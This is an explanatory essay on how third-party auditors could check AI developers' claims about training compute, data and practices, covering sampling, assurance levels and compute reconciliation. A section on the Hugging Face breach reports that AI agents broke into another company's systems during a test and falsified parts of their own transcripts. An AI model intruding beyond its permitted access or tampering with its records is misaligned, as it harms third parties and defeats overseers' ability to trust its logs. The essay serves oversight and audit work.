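# Can third-party auditors verify AI training-run claims without deep technical competence?

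## Training runs, the claims made about them, and what an auditor does

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those weights, from the first pass over a large text collection to the last round of corrections. Developers make claims about how much computing power a run took, what data went into it, and which practices the staff followed. Regulators, customers and investors act on these claims, but outsiders can rarely check them directly.

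In other industries, a third-party auditor checks a company's claims and reports a conclusion. The auditor is independent of both the company and those who rely on its claims. For AI, suitable people are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the leading companies, describes a small pool of technical experts, many of whom hold equity in those companies. This shortage is why there is interest in how much a generalist auditor could verify. A generalist is skilled in evidence, sampling, records and interviews but not in machine-learning engineering. A specialist, as the term is used here, can read training code, configurations and logs and judge whether they show what the developer claims.

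### From raw data to a finished model

The Swiss Apertus project is a convenient example because its team publishes nearly everything, including its mistakes. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS built two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

The team first reviewed each dataset's source, version and licence. It left out closed and non-commercial material, stripped personal information from the text, and dropped web pages whose owners had opted out of crawling. Software then split the text, images and sound into tokens, the small numbered pieces that a model processes. The team froze the list of datasets before each stage because the sampling plan depends on the whole list, and changing the list mid-stage would silently repeat some documents and skip others.

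In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the weights after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. Apertus 1.5 started from the weights of Apertus 1.0, which had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens. The smaller model was trained on roughly 4 trillion more. The larger one was trained on 2 trillion more, half of what the team had intended, because the team needed the machines for the next project.

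Fine-tuning follows and uses a far smaller set of worked examples (3.7 million in the text part of the Apertus set). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Both Apertus models then had a further round of training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the smaller model had another round to align it with the project's published charter of values.

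The boundaries between these stages are blurry. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) places "midtraining" between pre-training and everything after it, but notes that the term has no standard definition. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of two coding models, counts a mid-training stage of roughly 60 billion tokens as part of post-training. The Apertus team mixed about 3 billion tokens of instruction-style examples, which are typical of fine-tuning, into pre-training. So a developer's claim that "we filtered the pre-training data" may cover more or less than a listener assumes, and an auditor has to establish which computations it covers before checking anything.

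Each stage leaves records behind.

| Record | What it holds | Who makes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data manifest | The datasets and versions that went in, ideally with a provenance record for each (where it came from and what the team did to it) | Developer's data staff |
| Configuration file, launch script | Settings of the run: model size, batch size, location of the data | Developer's engineers |
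| Training log | Prediction error step by step, tokens consumed, crashes and restarts | Developer's software |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the weights at one moment | Developer's software |
| Cluster schedule | Which job held which machines, and when | Whoever operates the data centre |
| Invoice | Machine time, hardware or electricity bought | The supplier |

The records in the last two rows deserve extra weight because someone other than the developer may have written them, although a company that owns its data centre writes its own schedule. Some open projects publish much of the rest. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage, with configurations, data mixtures and code, so that outsiders can audit each one. The leading commercial developers keep most such material confidential, and an auditor sees it only if the developer agrees or is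 compelled to share it.

Records can be wrong or missing even in an honest project. The Apertus team discarded its first attempt at the opening stage of the 8-billion model, and Xu and colleagues give two reasons. The learning rate, which sets how large a step the software takes when it adjusts the weights, was twice what it should have been. The model had also never received whole sections of the text (quality English web pages, mathematics, code). The corpus was scattered across personal directories with "no single manifest", so the launch scripts found only part of it, and no warning appeared. The prediction error on text eventually recovered, but the test scores did not. Later, an automatic clean-up on the cluster deleted parts of the prepared corpus, which the team could rebuild from its scripts. Near the end of one stage of the 70-billion run, some datasets ran out and the actual mixture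 drifted away from the one planned, so a configuration file may not match what happened in the run.

### Compute, data and practices

Training-run claims, statements about a run that could be true or false, fall into three kinds.

One example of a compute claim is in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports that training the larger of two models whose weights the company released took 2.1 million H100-hours. An H100-hour is one Nvidia H100 chip working, or at least reserved, for one hour. Other developers and many rules instead count FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers. Converting between the two units requires an assumption about how busy the chips were.

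The Apertus report claims that the team trained only on openly available data and respected crawler opt-outs retroactively, so if a site owner opts out this year, the team also removes earlier copies of the page. The team could apply opt-outs to images only where a dataset kept the address of the page on which the image appeared. For other datasets, it recorded that such filtering was not technically available. Where filtering was possible, the team still had to choose a rule. For one large collection of web pages with images, its rule removes about 2% of the material, while a strict allow-list would have removed about 96%. Either could be described as respecting opt-outs, so an auditor cannot check the claim without first settling which rule it refers to.

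Practice claims concern what the staff did. Xu and colleagues state that they decontaminated all the text datasets for fine-tuning against evaluation benchmarks, meaning that they removed material that overlapped with the tests they would later use to score the model, since such overlap inflates scores. This claim also concerns the data, but the evidence for it is a procedure and its traces, such as a script, a list of removals or someone's memory. Such a claim can be true and still mislead. While the team was preparing the pre-training corpus, a bug in its decontamination script removed an entire dataset because of a single flagged sample. The team caught the error before training, but an outsider who had asked only whether the script had run would have been told, truthfully, that it had.

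### Accuracy and completeness

All three kinds of claim can concern accuracy or completeness, a distinction familiar to financial auditors. An accuracy claim states that what the developer disclosed is correct, while a completeness claim states that the developer left out nothing relevant. OpenAI's figure of 2.1 million hours is an accuracy claim about one named run. Establishing that the company carried out no other large run that year would require a different statement and a different audit.

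*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, is unusually explicit about the difference. Its table of GPU-hours (hours of chip time) includes entries as small as 139 for an initial warm-up and 8 for a final compression step, and totals about 53,000. According to the accompanying text, this excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and ablations, which are trial runs that change one ingredient to see what it contributed. The *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) paper, on an image generator, gives figures both with and without such work: about 0.72 million GPU-hours for the experiments in the main paper, and about 1.1 million for the whole project, including failed runs and side experiments. More than a third of the computing was therefore outside the main account. That is one project, of a different type,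 and the share elsewhere could be much smaller or larger. Leaving this computing out isn't necessarily wrong. The discarded Apertus run, for example, belongs in a total of the electricity used, but arguably not in a figure for how much training the released model received.

To test an accuracy claim, the auditor starts from the run that the developer named and follows its records. Completeness is harder to test because the auditor is looking for something that may have no name and no records, or none that the developer has handed over. Brundage and colleagues call this the "completeness problem". The auditor can address it by finding a total from another source and checking whether the declared items account for all of it. Such a total exists for computing power, at least in principle, because a developer has a finite number of chips. Compute accounting means reconciling all that capacity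 with the uses that the developer reports.

Auditors have no comparable stock of data to count. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that a developer could present a false or partial training set. Retraining the model and comparing the results would not generally expose this, because identical code and data can yield different weights, and a second run is prohibitively expensive. Aguirre and Millet also see plenty of incentive for developers to under-report how much training a model took and how many unplanned changes they made to get a working product. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about pre-training, uses a transparency indicator for code that lets third parties train the model, but the released code need not match what the developer ran internally.

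Many completeness claims look like accuracy claims, but words like "only" and "all" distinguish them. The Apertus team says it used *only* openly available data. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning with *only* verifiable rewards, meaning scores based on checking the answer, and adds that the company tracks *all* training runs with their full lineage. One closed dataset or untracked run would refute such a claim, but confirming it requires some reason to think that the auditor has seen everything.

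### What makes a check an audit

The value of a check depends partly on who does it. A first-party check is done by the developer itself, a second-party check by someone with a stake in the result, such as a customer or an investor, and a third-party check by an auditor who belongs to neither side. An internal audit department is still first-party, even if it works separately from the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues consider such departments not independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. Diakopoulos (2026) is slightly more favorable in *Auditing AI Behavior*, arguing that an internal audit's value depends on the unit's power and independence, though a product team checking itself would do better to call its work an evaluation rather than an audit.

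The AI industry uses "third-party" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading developers, lists three jobs for outsiders: confirming the developer's own tests, applying different tests, and supplementing the developer's staff when they lack expertise or time. Outsiders who do the third job may do it very well, but they are working as contractors rather than auditors.

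Most of what that report describes is capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator can do much of this by questioning the finished model. A training-run claim is about the past, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from the model's answers about how many chip-hours went into it. Brundage and colleagues therefore distinguish evaluation, which measures properties, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and they give "a training compute figure" as an example of something to verify. They use "audit" to mean a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which may include both evaluation and verification.

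Auditors also state how confident they are. In other industries they offer either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor makes enquiries, reads what the company provides, and reports that nothing seemed wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to say that the claim is right. Brundage and colleagues illustrate the difference in tone with two sample conclusions. In the first, the auditors found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability after three weeks of testing. In the second, after months of work, they had reproduced the company's internal evaluations and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure.

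Limited assurance relies on representations, which are formal statements by the developer that the auditor accepts without direct evidence. Reasonable assurance relies on them less, but it is still some way from certainty and is better at catching mistakes than fraud. Of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, even the one they equate with reasonable assurance would miss an undisclosed training run. An auditor can therefore check the accuracy of every disclosed figure thoroughly and competently, yet have little to say about whether the disclosures are complete.

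### Three layers of competence

"Technical competence" covers at least three different abilities. The first is audit skill, which includes knowing what would count as evidence, drawing a fair sample, tracing a figure to its source, and noticing when two people's accounts disagree. The second is knowing the subject well enough to understand what a checkpoint or a launch script is, which records a run should have left, and when an explanation makes no sense. The third is the ability to redo the engineering by reading the training code, rerunning part of the job, and judging whether the result follows.

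The two faults in the discarded Apertus run fall on different sides of this division. Judging that the learning rate was too high takes an engineer, and even the engineers got it wrong at first, because small-scale trials had favoured the higher value. The missing text is closer to an inventory error. An auditor with no idea how to train a model could have asked for the list of datasets, learned that none existed, and reported that. It is less clear whether the auditor would have discovered which text was missing. That would have meant comparing the planned mixture with the files that the launch scripts opened, which takes some technical knowledge. An auditor who only glanced at the training log would have been falsely reassured by the falling error.

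People who think generalists can do most of an audit point out that auditors in many fields check things they could not build. Brundage and colleagues note that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does. Nuclear construction also has a long history of independent inspection. On this view, a claim about chip-hours is essentially a claim about quantities and records, and auditors are trained to find misstated quantities. When a question needs engineering judgement, the auditor can hire specialists. Brundage and colleagues expect this to be common, with a lead auditor subcontracting to specialists but answering for the whole audit.

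The opposing view is that auditors cannot oversee what they do not understand. Brundage and colleagues hold a version of this view. They want auditors to have, at a minimum, "deep expertise" in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, though a team or consortium may supply it. The Frontier Model Forum asks people who rerun capability tests, a more technical job than adding up machine hours, to be proficient in AI architectures and know the particular risk. The concern behind these requirements is serious, because an auditor who cannot read a log must ask the developer what it means, and the answer is another claim by the developer. Such an auditor may not notice that a record is missing, or may sample the tidy part of the system because it is easier to understand. Hiring a specialist helps, but somebody still has to judge the specialist's work.

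Both views could be right about different claims. Adding up the hours of one named run from a cloud provider's records seems to require only audit skill and modest technical literacy. Confirming that reinforcement learning used only verifiable rewards probably requires reading the code that computed them. It is therefore more useful to ask which layer of competence each claim needs, though for many claims the answer is not obvious in advance.

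## Setting the scope and depth of the inspection

The technical skill an auditor needs depends on exactly what the developer claims, and most published claims are too vague to show how much is needed. The auditor's first job is therefore to make the wording precise, and the next is to decide how many records to examine and how far to trust the developer's account of them.

### From a vague sentence to a test plan

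Suppose the documentation for a new model contains the sentence "We carefully remove test questions from our training data," which is similar to a claim the Apertus team made. No evidence could refute this sentence as written. If the auditor finds a test question in the data, the developer can reply that the sentence was about a different stage of training, or that careful people still miss things. To make the claim testable, the auditor and the developer have to agree on five points.

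| Point to settle | Question | Answer in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run | Which computation? | The fine-tuning run behind the released model, identified by its job number on the cluster schedule |
| Period | Between which dates? | From the creation of the first data file to the end of the run |
| Population | Which records does the claim cover? | All 6,000 data files that the run opened, according to the storage system's log |
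| Tolerance | How many faults are acceptable? | Up to 1% of the files |
| Refuting evidence | What would show that the claim is false? | More than 60 files with no screening record, or with one dated after the run opened the file |

The restated claim is that the company screened at least 99% of the 6,000 files, and did so before the run opened them. This is duller than the original, but evidence can now contradict it. A plan for testing it might go like this:

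1. The auditor gets the log of opened files from whoever operates the storage system, not from the team that prepared the data. The auditor then checks that the files add up to roughly the number of tokens in the training log, allowing for files that the run read more than once.
2. The auditor picks 299 of the files at random, for reasons explained below.
3. For each file, the auditor finds the screening record and compares its date with the time at which the run opened the file.
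4. A specialist inserts known test questions into copies of a few files and runs the developer's script on them, to see whether it finds the questions and what else it deletes.
5. If any of the 299 files lacks a valid record, the auditor follows a rule that both sides accepted beforehand, such as extending the check to all 6,000.

A generalist can do nearly all of this. The fourth step needs a specialist because the restated claim could be true even if the script were broken, as the Apertus team's once was. Less obviously, the auditor also needs a specialist at the start, when the parties define "screened". If the script looks only for exact copies of a question, the developer could screen every file and still leave in thousands of lightly reworded questions, so the claim would be nearly worthless even if the generalist tested it flawlessly.

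### How many records to check

If a share *p* of the files is faulty, a file picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* such files are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of catching a fault, the auditor needs *n* to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). For a fault rate of 5% this comes to 58.4, so the auditor checks 59 files. For 1% it comes to 298.1, hence the 299 in the plan. The formula is approximately 3/*p*, which gives about 3,000 files for a fault rate of one in a thousand. The number of files the run opened barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 are enough whether the run opened 6,000 or 6 million.

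If all 299 files are sound, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the population are faulty. This means only that if 1% or more were faulty, a sample of this size would expose at least one fault at least 95 times in 100. Allowing one fault in the sample requires 93 files instead of 59, or 473 instead of 299. The auditor has to choose the plan before inspecting any files, because enlarging a sample until it passes weakens the guarantee.

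By the same arithmetic, sampling is a poor way to find one hidden thing. If only one of the 6,000 files matters, a sample of 299 has about a 5% chance (299/6,000) of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to open 5,700 files. Sampling works well for detecting widespread sloppiness, but a secret training run may be a single entry among thousands of legitimate jobs.

Auditors can improve the odds by sampling chip-hours at random instead of runs, which makes large runs more likely to be drawn. If a run used 10% of all recorded chip-hours, 59 random draws would hit it at least once with a probability of 99.8%. However large the sample, a run that the developer left off the record cannot be drawn, so to detect it the auditor needs compute accounting or some other total that the developer does not control.

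Letting the developer choose the list causes a similar problem. Suppose the developer hands over 500 files that it considers representative. If the auditor picks 59 of them at random and all are clean, that supports a conclusion about the 500 but not about the other 5,500. The 500 can be unrepresentative even if the developer is honest, because people naturally hand over what is easiest to find.

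### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Outside investigators ran into this problem in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents in a cybersecurity test. It let three researchers investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a METR contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

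METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) began with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 random messages from a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate, and looked for each message's author among the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

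OpenAI had earlier preferred to use the smaller set and let the report state its limits, because collecting the rest would take time. After the 30% estimate, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. When the researchers repeated their test on the enlarged set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for about six more. METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The best estimate from the sample is 99%, but with only 100 messages, the true share could be as low as about 95%.

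An auditor can check almost any list this way, by taking items from a different record and seeing whether the list contains them. A generalist could design such a test, but running it on transcripts that were often millions of tokens long took specialists and AI tools.

The terms of the engagement also limited what the researchers could find. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists those terms as three researchers, six days at OpenAI's offices, seven questions agreed beforehand, and no ability to query the main model involved. METR's own account confirms this. The visit was initially two days, and OpenAI twice invited the team back. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the other, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. OpenAI also told the team that it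 had deactivated the main model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited the investigation to the single week of the attack. METR says the agreed window was 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, so the newspaper's description is close to what happened in practice.

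The extra days mattered a great deal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told The Indian Express that the team grasped some of the big concepts, such as how the agents organized themselves, only on its last day. The team also learned on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The researchers found these falsifications, which were small experiments, in about 7% of the transcripts. An investigation that had ended on schedule would probably have missed this tampering with the records it relied on.

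The agreed scope excluded the agents' earlier misbehavior in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the investigation had covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent for the industry. Both claims can be true, and METR itself praises OpenAI's openness within that scope.

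The exclusions are especially frustrating for anyone interested in training-run claims. One researcher remarked that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might have explained some of what they did, but checking this was out of scope. The scope also excluded whether the main model, which OpenAI described as a research model not intended for release, might have generated training data for models that were intended for release. METR had proposed in July that a full investigation should examine whether misbehavior traces back to specific reinforcement learning runs, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR acknowledged that an investigation of that breadth could take weeks or months.

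Even the scope of the investigation depended on a claim by OpenAI. The company chose 26 June as the start because, it said, a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository on that day. The researchers had no mandate to check whether this was the first time.

### Abstraction errors

An auditor can answer a narrow question correctly and still mislead readers about what the question didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from judging the whole of a company's activity by one part. They expect such errors to be common at AI companies because auditors, often unintentionally, examine what is easiest to read instead of what carries the most risk.

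One form is "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the most visible model and misses riskier ones elsewhere in the company. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, by METR's estimate, so an audit of only OpenAI's public products could have found no problems with them and missed the research model entirely. Another form is "configuration drift", in which the auditor tests one set-up and the company runs another, perhaps with a looser filter or an extra tool. Something similar can happen in training runs, as when the Apertus data mixture drifted from the planned one.

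Brundage and colleagues also warn that safe components can make an unsafe whole. Similarly, true claims about separate stages of training could add up to a misleading account. A developer might truthfully report that it filtered its pre-training text, then fine-tune the model on answers written by another model whose training text nobody had filtered. Their remaining example is a company that protects its public product well but leaves its training machines and experiment records exposed. This matters to an auditor of a training run because an intruder who can get into those records may be able to change the evidence.

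As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues recommend treating the company as the unit of analysis and examining its hardware and decision-making as well as its models. This is expensive, and it seems excessive for an accuracy claim about one named run. An auditor can check that run's chip-hours without assessing the whole company, and no abstraction error occurs unless somebody reads the result as a verdict on the developer. To check a claim that the company carried out no other large run, however, the auditor has to examine the whole company.

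### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit could have found. The access column below lists what matters most for training runs. Each level adds to the access given at the previous one.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | Can detect | Would miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
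| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; written statements about training | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed runs; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs; compute allocation records; parts of the training data; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed runs; problems in unsampled areas; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
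| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; detailed logs with compute accounting; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed runs, if the compute accounting is adequate | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspections at short notice; physical tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including relatively small hidden runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in established cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

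AAL-1 is of little use for checking a training-run claim, because most of what the auditor learns about training comes from the developer's statements. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and could carry out something like the screening test above, but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, since they consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Even if developers followed these recommendations in full, an auditor could not confirm that a company had disclosed all its large runs.

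Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are rough, and they may be too low for some kinds of work. METR estimates that its team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in six days of analysis. That amount excludes salaries and is already within the range for an entire AAL-1 engagement. But reading a thousand enormous transcripts is unusually demanding, and an auditor who mainly needs invoices and schedules should use much less.

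The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed. The forecast depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets, and it is hard to say whether it held, partly because the body that would accredit auditors was only a recommendation in the same paper. The Hugging Face investigation had some features of AAL-2 or better, including raw internal records and in-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, but it lasted days instead of months and did not cover training. Goyal and colleagues cite a newer arrangement, Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on "embedded evaluation", announced in September 2026. Embedded evaluators get significant access, so this may become a route to AAL-2, though the announcement does not show that an audit has been completed. On this evidence, developers have begun to grant some of the necessary access, but a full AAL-2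 audit of a training run has yet to be demonstrated. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still in the future.

### Can an auditor make up for missing access?

Developers resist deep access because it could expose their trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how far an auditor with shallower access could compensate by testing more or using better tools.

The researchers simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to reach the audit's verdict from limited information. They varied three resources: access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's answers alone, through the probabilities behind the answers, to the internal calculations in successive layers of the model. Data meant the number of queries to the model and compute meant the size of the probe, not the data and compute used in training. The researchers ran every combination 64 times and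 looked for cases where more of one resource made up for less of another.

Whether more queries or deeper access helped more depended on the task. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small models. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone.

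Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small models, probes given only the final predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of probe size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06.

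The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With 3,000 transcripts but no view of the internal layers, the probes scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. But when the researchers tested the best-equipped probes on types of lies they had not trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The study's contour charts also somewhat overstate the probes' performance, because they show the best of the 64 runs on the test data. A better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources, though.

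All three tasks concern the behavior or outputs of a model that can be queried, not claims about a training run. The researchers can score the probe because they know the right answer in advance. For a claim about a past run, the relevant resources would be logs, schedules, invoices and the memories of staff, but Goyal and colleagues leave documentation, logs and access to training data for future work. The study therefore doesn't show how many extra interviews would make up for a missing log.

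The manipulation result suggests a limit, though. When the available material lacked the information the auditor needed, more of the same material did not help, and the same should be true of questioning a finished model about its training.

One response is to make the lack of access part of the result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the lowest of four ratings means "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". If inadequate access leaves even one item unrated, that item's stage of the AI lifecycle gets the lowest rating, and so does the whole system. This is harsh, since a developer that opens nine-tenths of its records gets the same overall rating as one that opens none. But it gives the developer a reason to open the rest, and it makes it harder for an auditor to quietly narrow the scope to what the developer was willing to show.

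## Checking a claim about computing power

Claims about compute are easier to check than claims about data or practices, because an auditor can calculate the compute used from two separate sets of records, and the results should match. One set covers the model and the tokens it processed, and the other covers the machines and how long they ran.

### Two estimates of one number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods in an annex, for developers who need to know whether EU rules apply to them. The architecture-based method counts the arithmetic that the model must have required:

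C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight for each token. To make a prediction, the software multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

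C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the utilisation, meaning the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

| Term | Who can supply it | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P, weights | The developer, or anyone who has the finished model | Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token |
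| D, tokens | The developer, from the training log | Almost nobody else has a record of it |
| N and L, chips and time | The cloud provider or data-centre operator, from the cluster schedule | The operator may be the developer |
| H, peak speed | The chip maker, from its data sheet | The data sheet lists several peaks |
| U, utilisation | The developer, or a specialist who knows similar runs | The developer may have calculated it from D |

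D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. One model in the Commission's annex processed its 61 billion training tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. An auditor who used the size of the dataset as D would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

The last risk in the table matters because engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the operations in the first formula by the number the chips could have done. If the auditor then uses that utilisation in the second formula, the two estimates will agree exactly, because the second is calculated from the first. To make the comparison meaningful, the auditor needs to get the hours and the tokens from different people and judge the utilisation against other runs.

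### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough figures for anyone to try this. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the software sends each token to a few blocks of weights ("experts") and skips the rest. The skipped weights cost almost no arithmetic, so P is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, the first formula gives

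6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reports 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of work, 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second). At full speed throughout, the chips could have performed

(2.788 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

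Dividing the first number by the second gives an implied utilisation of 33%. This is believable, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and a mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens back and forth between machines.

A slightly fairer comparison uses only the 2.664 million hours of pre-training, because the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only that stage. This leaves out 119,000 of the 2.788 million hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and raises the utilisation to 35%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a figure of about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. The difference is probably the computation needed to relate tokens to one another, which the formula leaves out. Using the paper's figure raises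 the utilisation to 39%.

Outsiders can also check P. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) adds up the weights layer by layer from the model's published dimensions and reaches 671 billion. Zhao and colleagues state that each token goes to nine experts. Counting nine experts per layer in the same table, instead of all 257, gives about 37 billion, which supports the smaller number.

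### Which errors the comparison catches

The comparison is good at exposing large mistakes. The European Commission offers the formula 6 × P × D for some "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token, so it defines P as the total number of weights. A generalist who used that definition for DeepSeek-V3 would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the main EU threshold. But the reported chips would have needed 600% utilisation to do that much computation, so the auditor would know something was wrong even without knowing about the model's mixture-of-experts design.

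Errors in units are just as easy to find. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI research tools, includes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours to train, a thousand times too many. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, that would have taken about 155 years. An AI fact-checker caught the error but wrongly claimed that DeepSeek's paper gives no training cost. The human reviewer correctly marked the fact-checker's verdict as right, despite the false claim in its reasoning.

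The method casts doubt on one of the Commission's own examples. The annex estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 1 billion weights, using 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the first formula, that estimate implies about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. The true utilisation was probably far below 50%, but the annex gives no token count for this model that could confirm this.

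Smaller discrepancies are much harder to detect. Suppose a specialist would accept any utilisation from 30% to 50% for a run like DeepSeek-V3. The reported hours would then be consistent with anything from 3.0 to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and therefore with training on as many as 22 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion. A developer could also report half the true number of tokens and half the true hours, and the implied utilisation would still be 33%.

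DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. The report gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. On 2,048 chips this takes about 54 days, consistent with the report's statement that pre-training lasted less than two months. A generalist can do this arithmetic in minutes, and it would expose a careless report. But all the figures come from DeepSeek, so an auditor would still want the hours from whoever operated the machines.

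### Precision and utilisation

A chip's peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. H100-class chips peak at 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work. Its utilisation was 33% measured against the 16-bit peak, or 17% against the 8-bit peak. Both percentages are correct and are based on the same number of operations.

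The choice of peak can cause a large error when an auditor has only the GPU-hours and must estimate compute from them. Someone who used the 8-bit peak and the Commission's 50% utilization figure would estimate 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, three times the architecture-based figure and only just below the EU threshold. An auditor could also mistakenly use the doubled peaks in Nvidia's data sheets, which apply only when half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern that ordinary training runs don't use.

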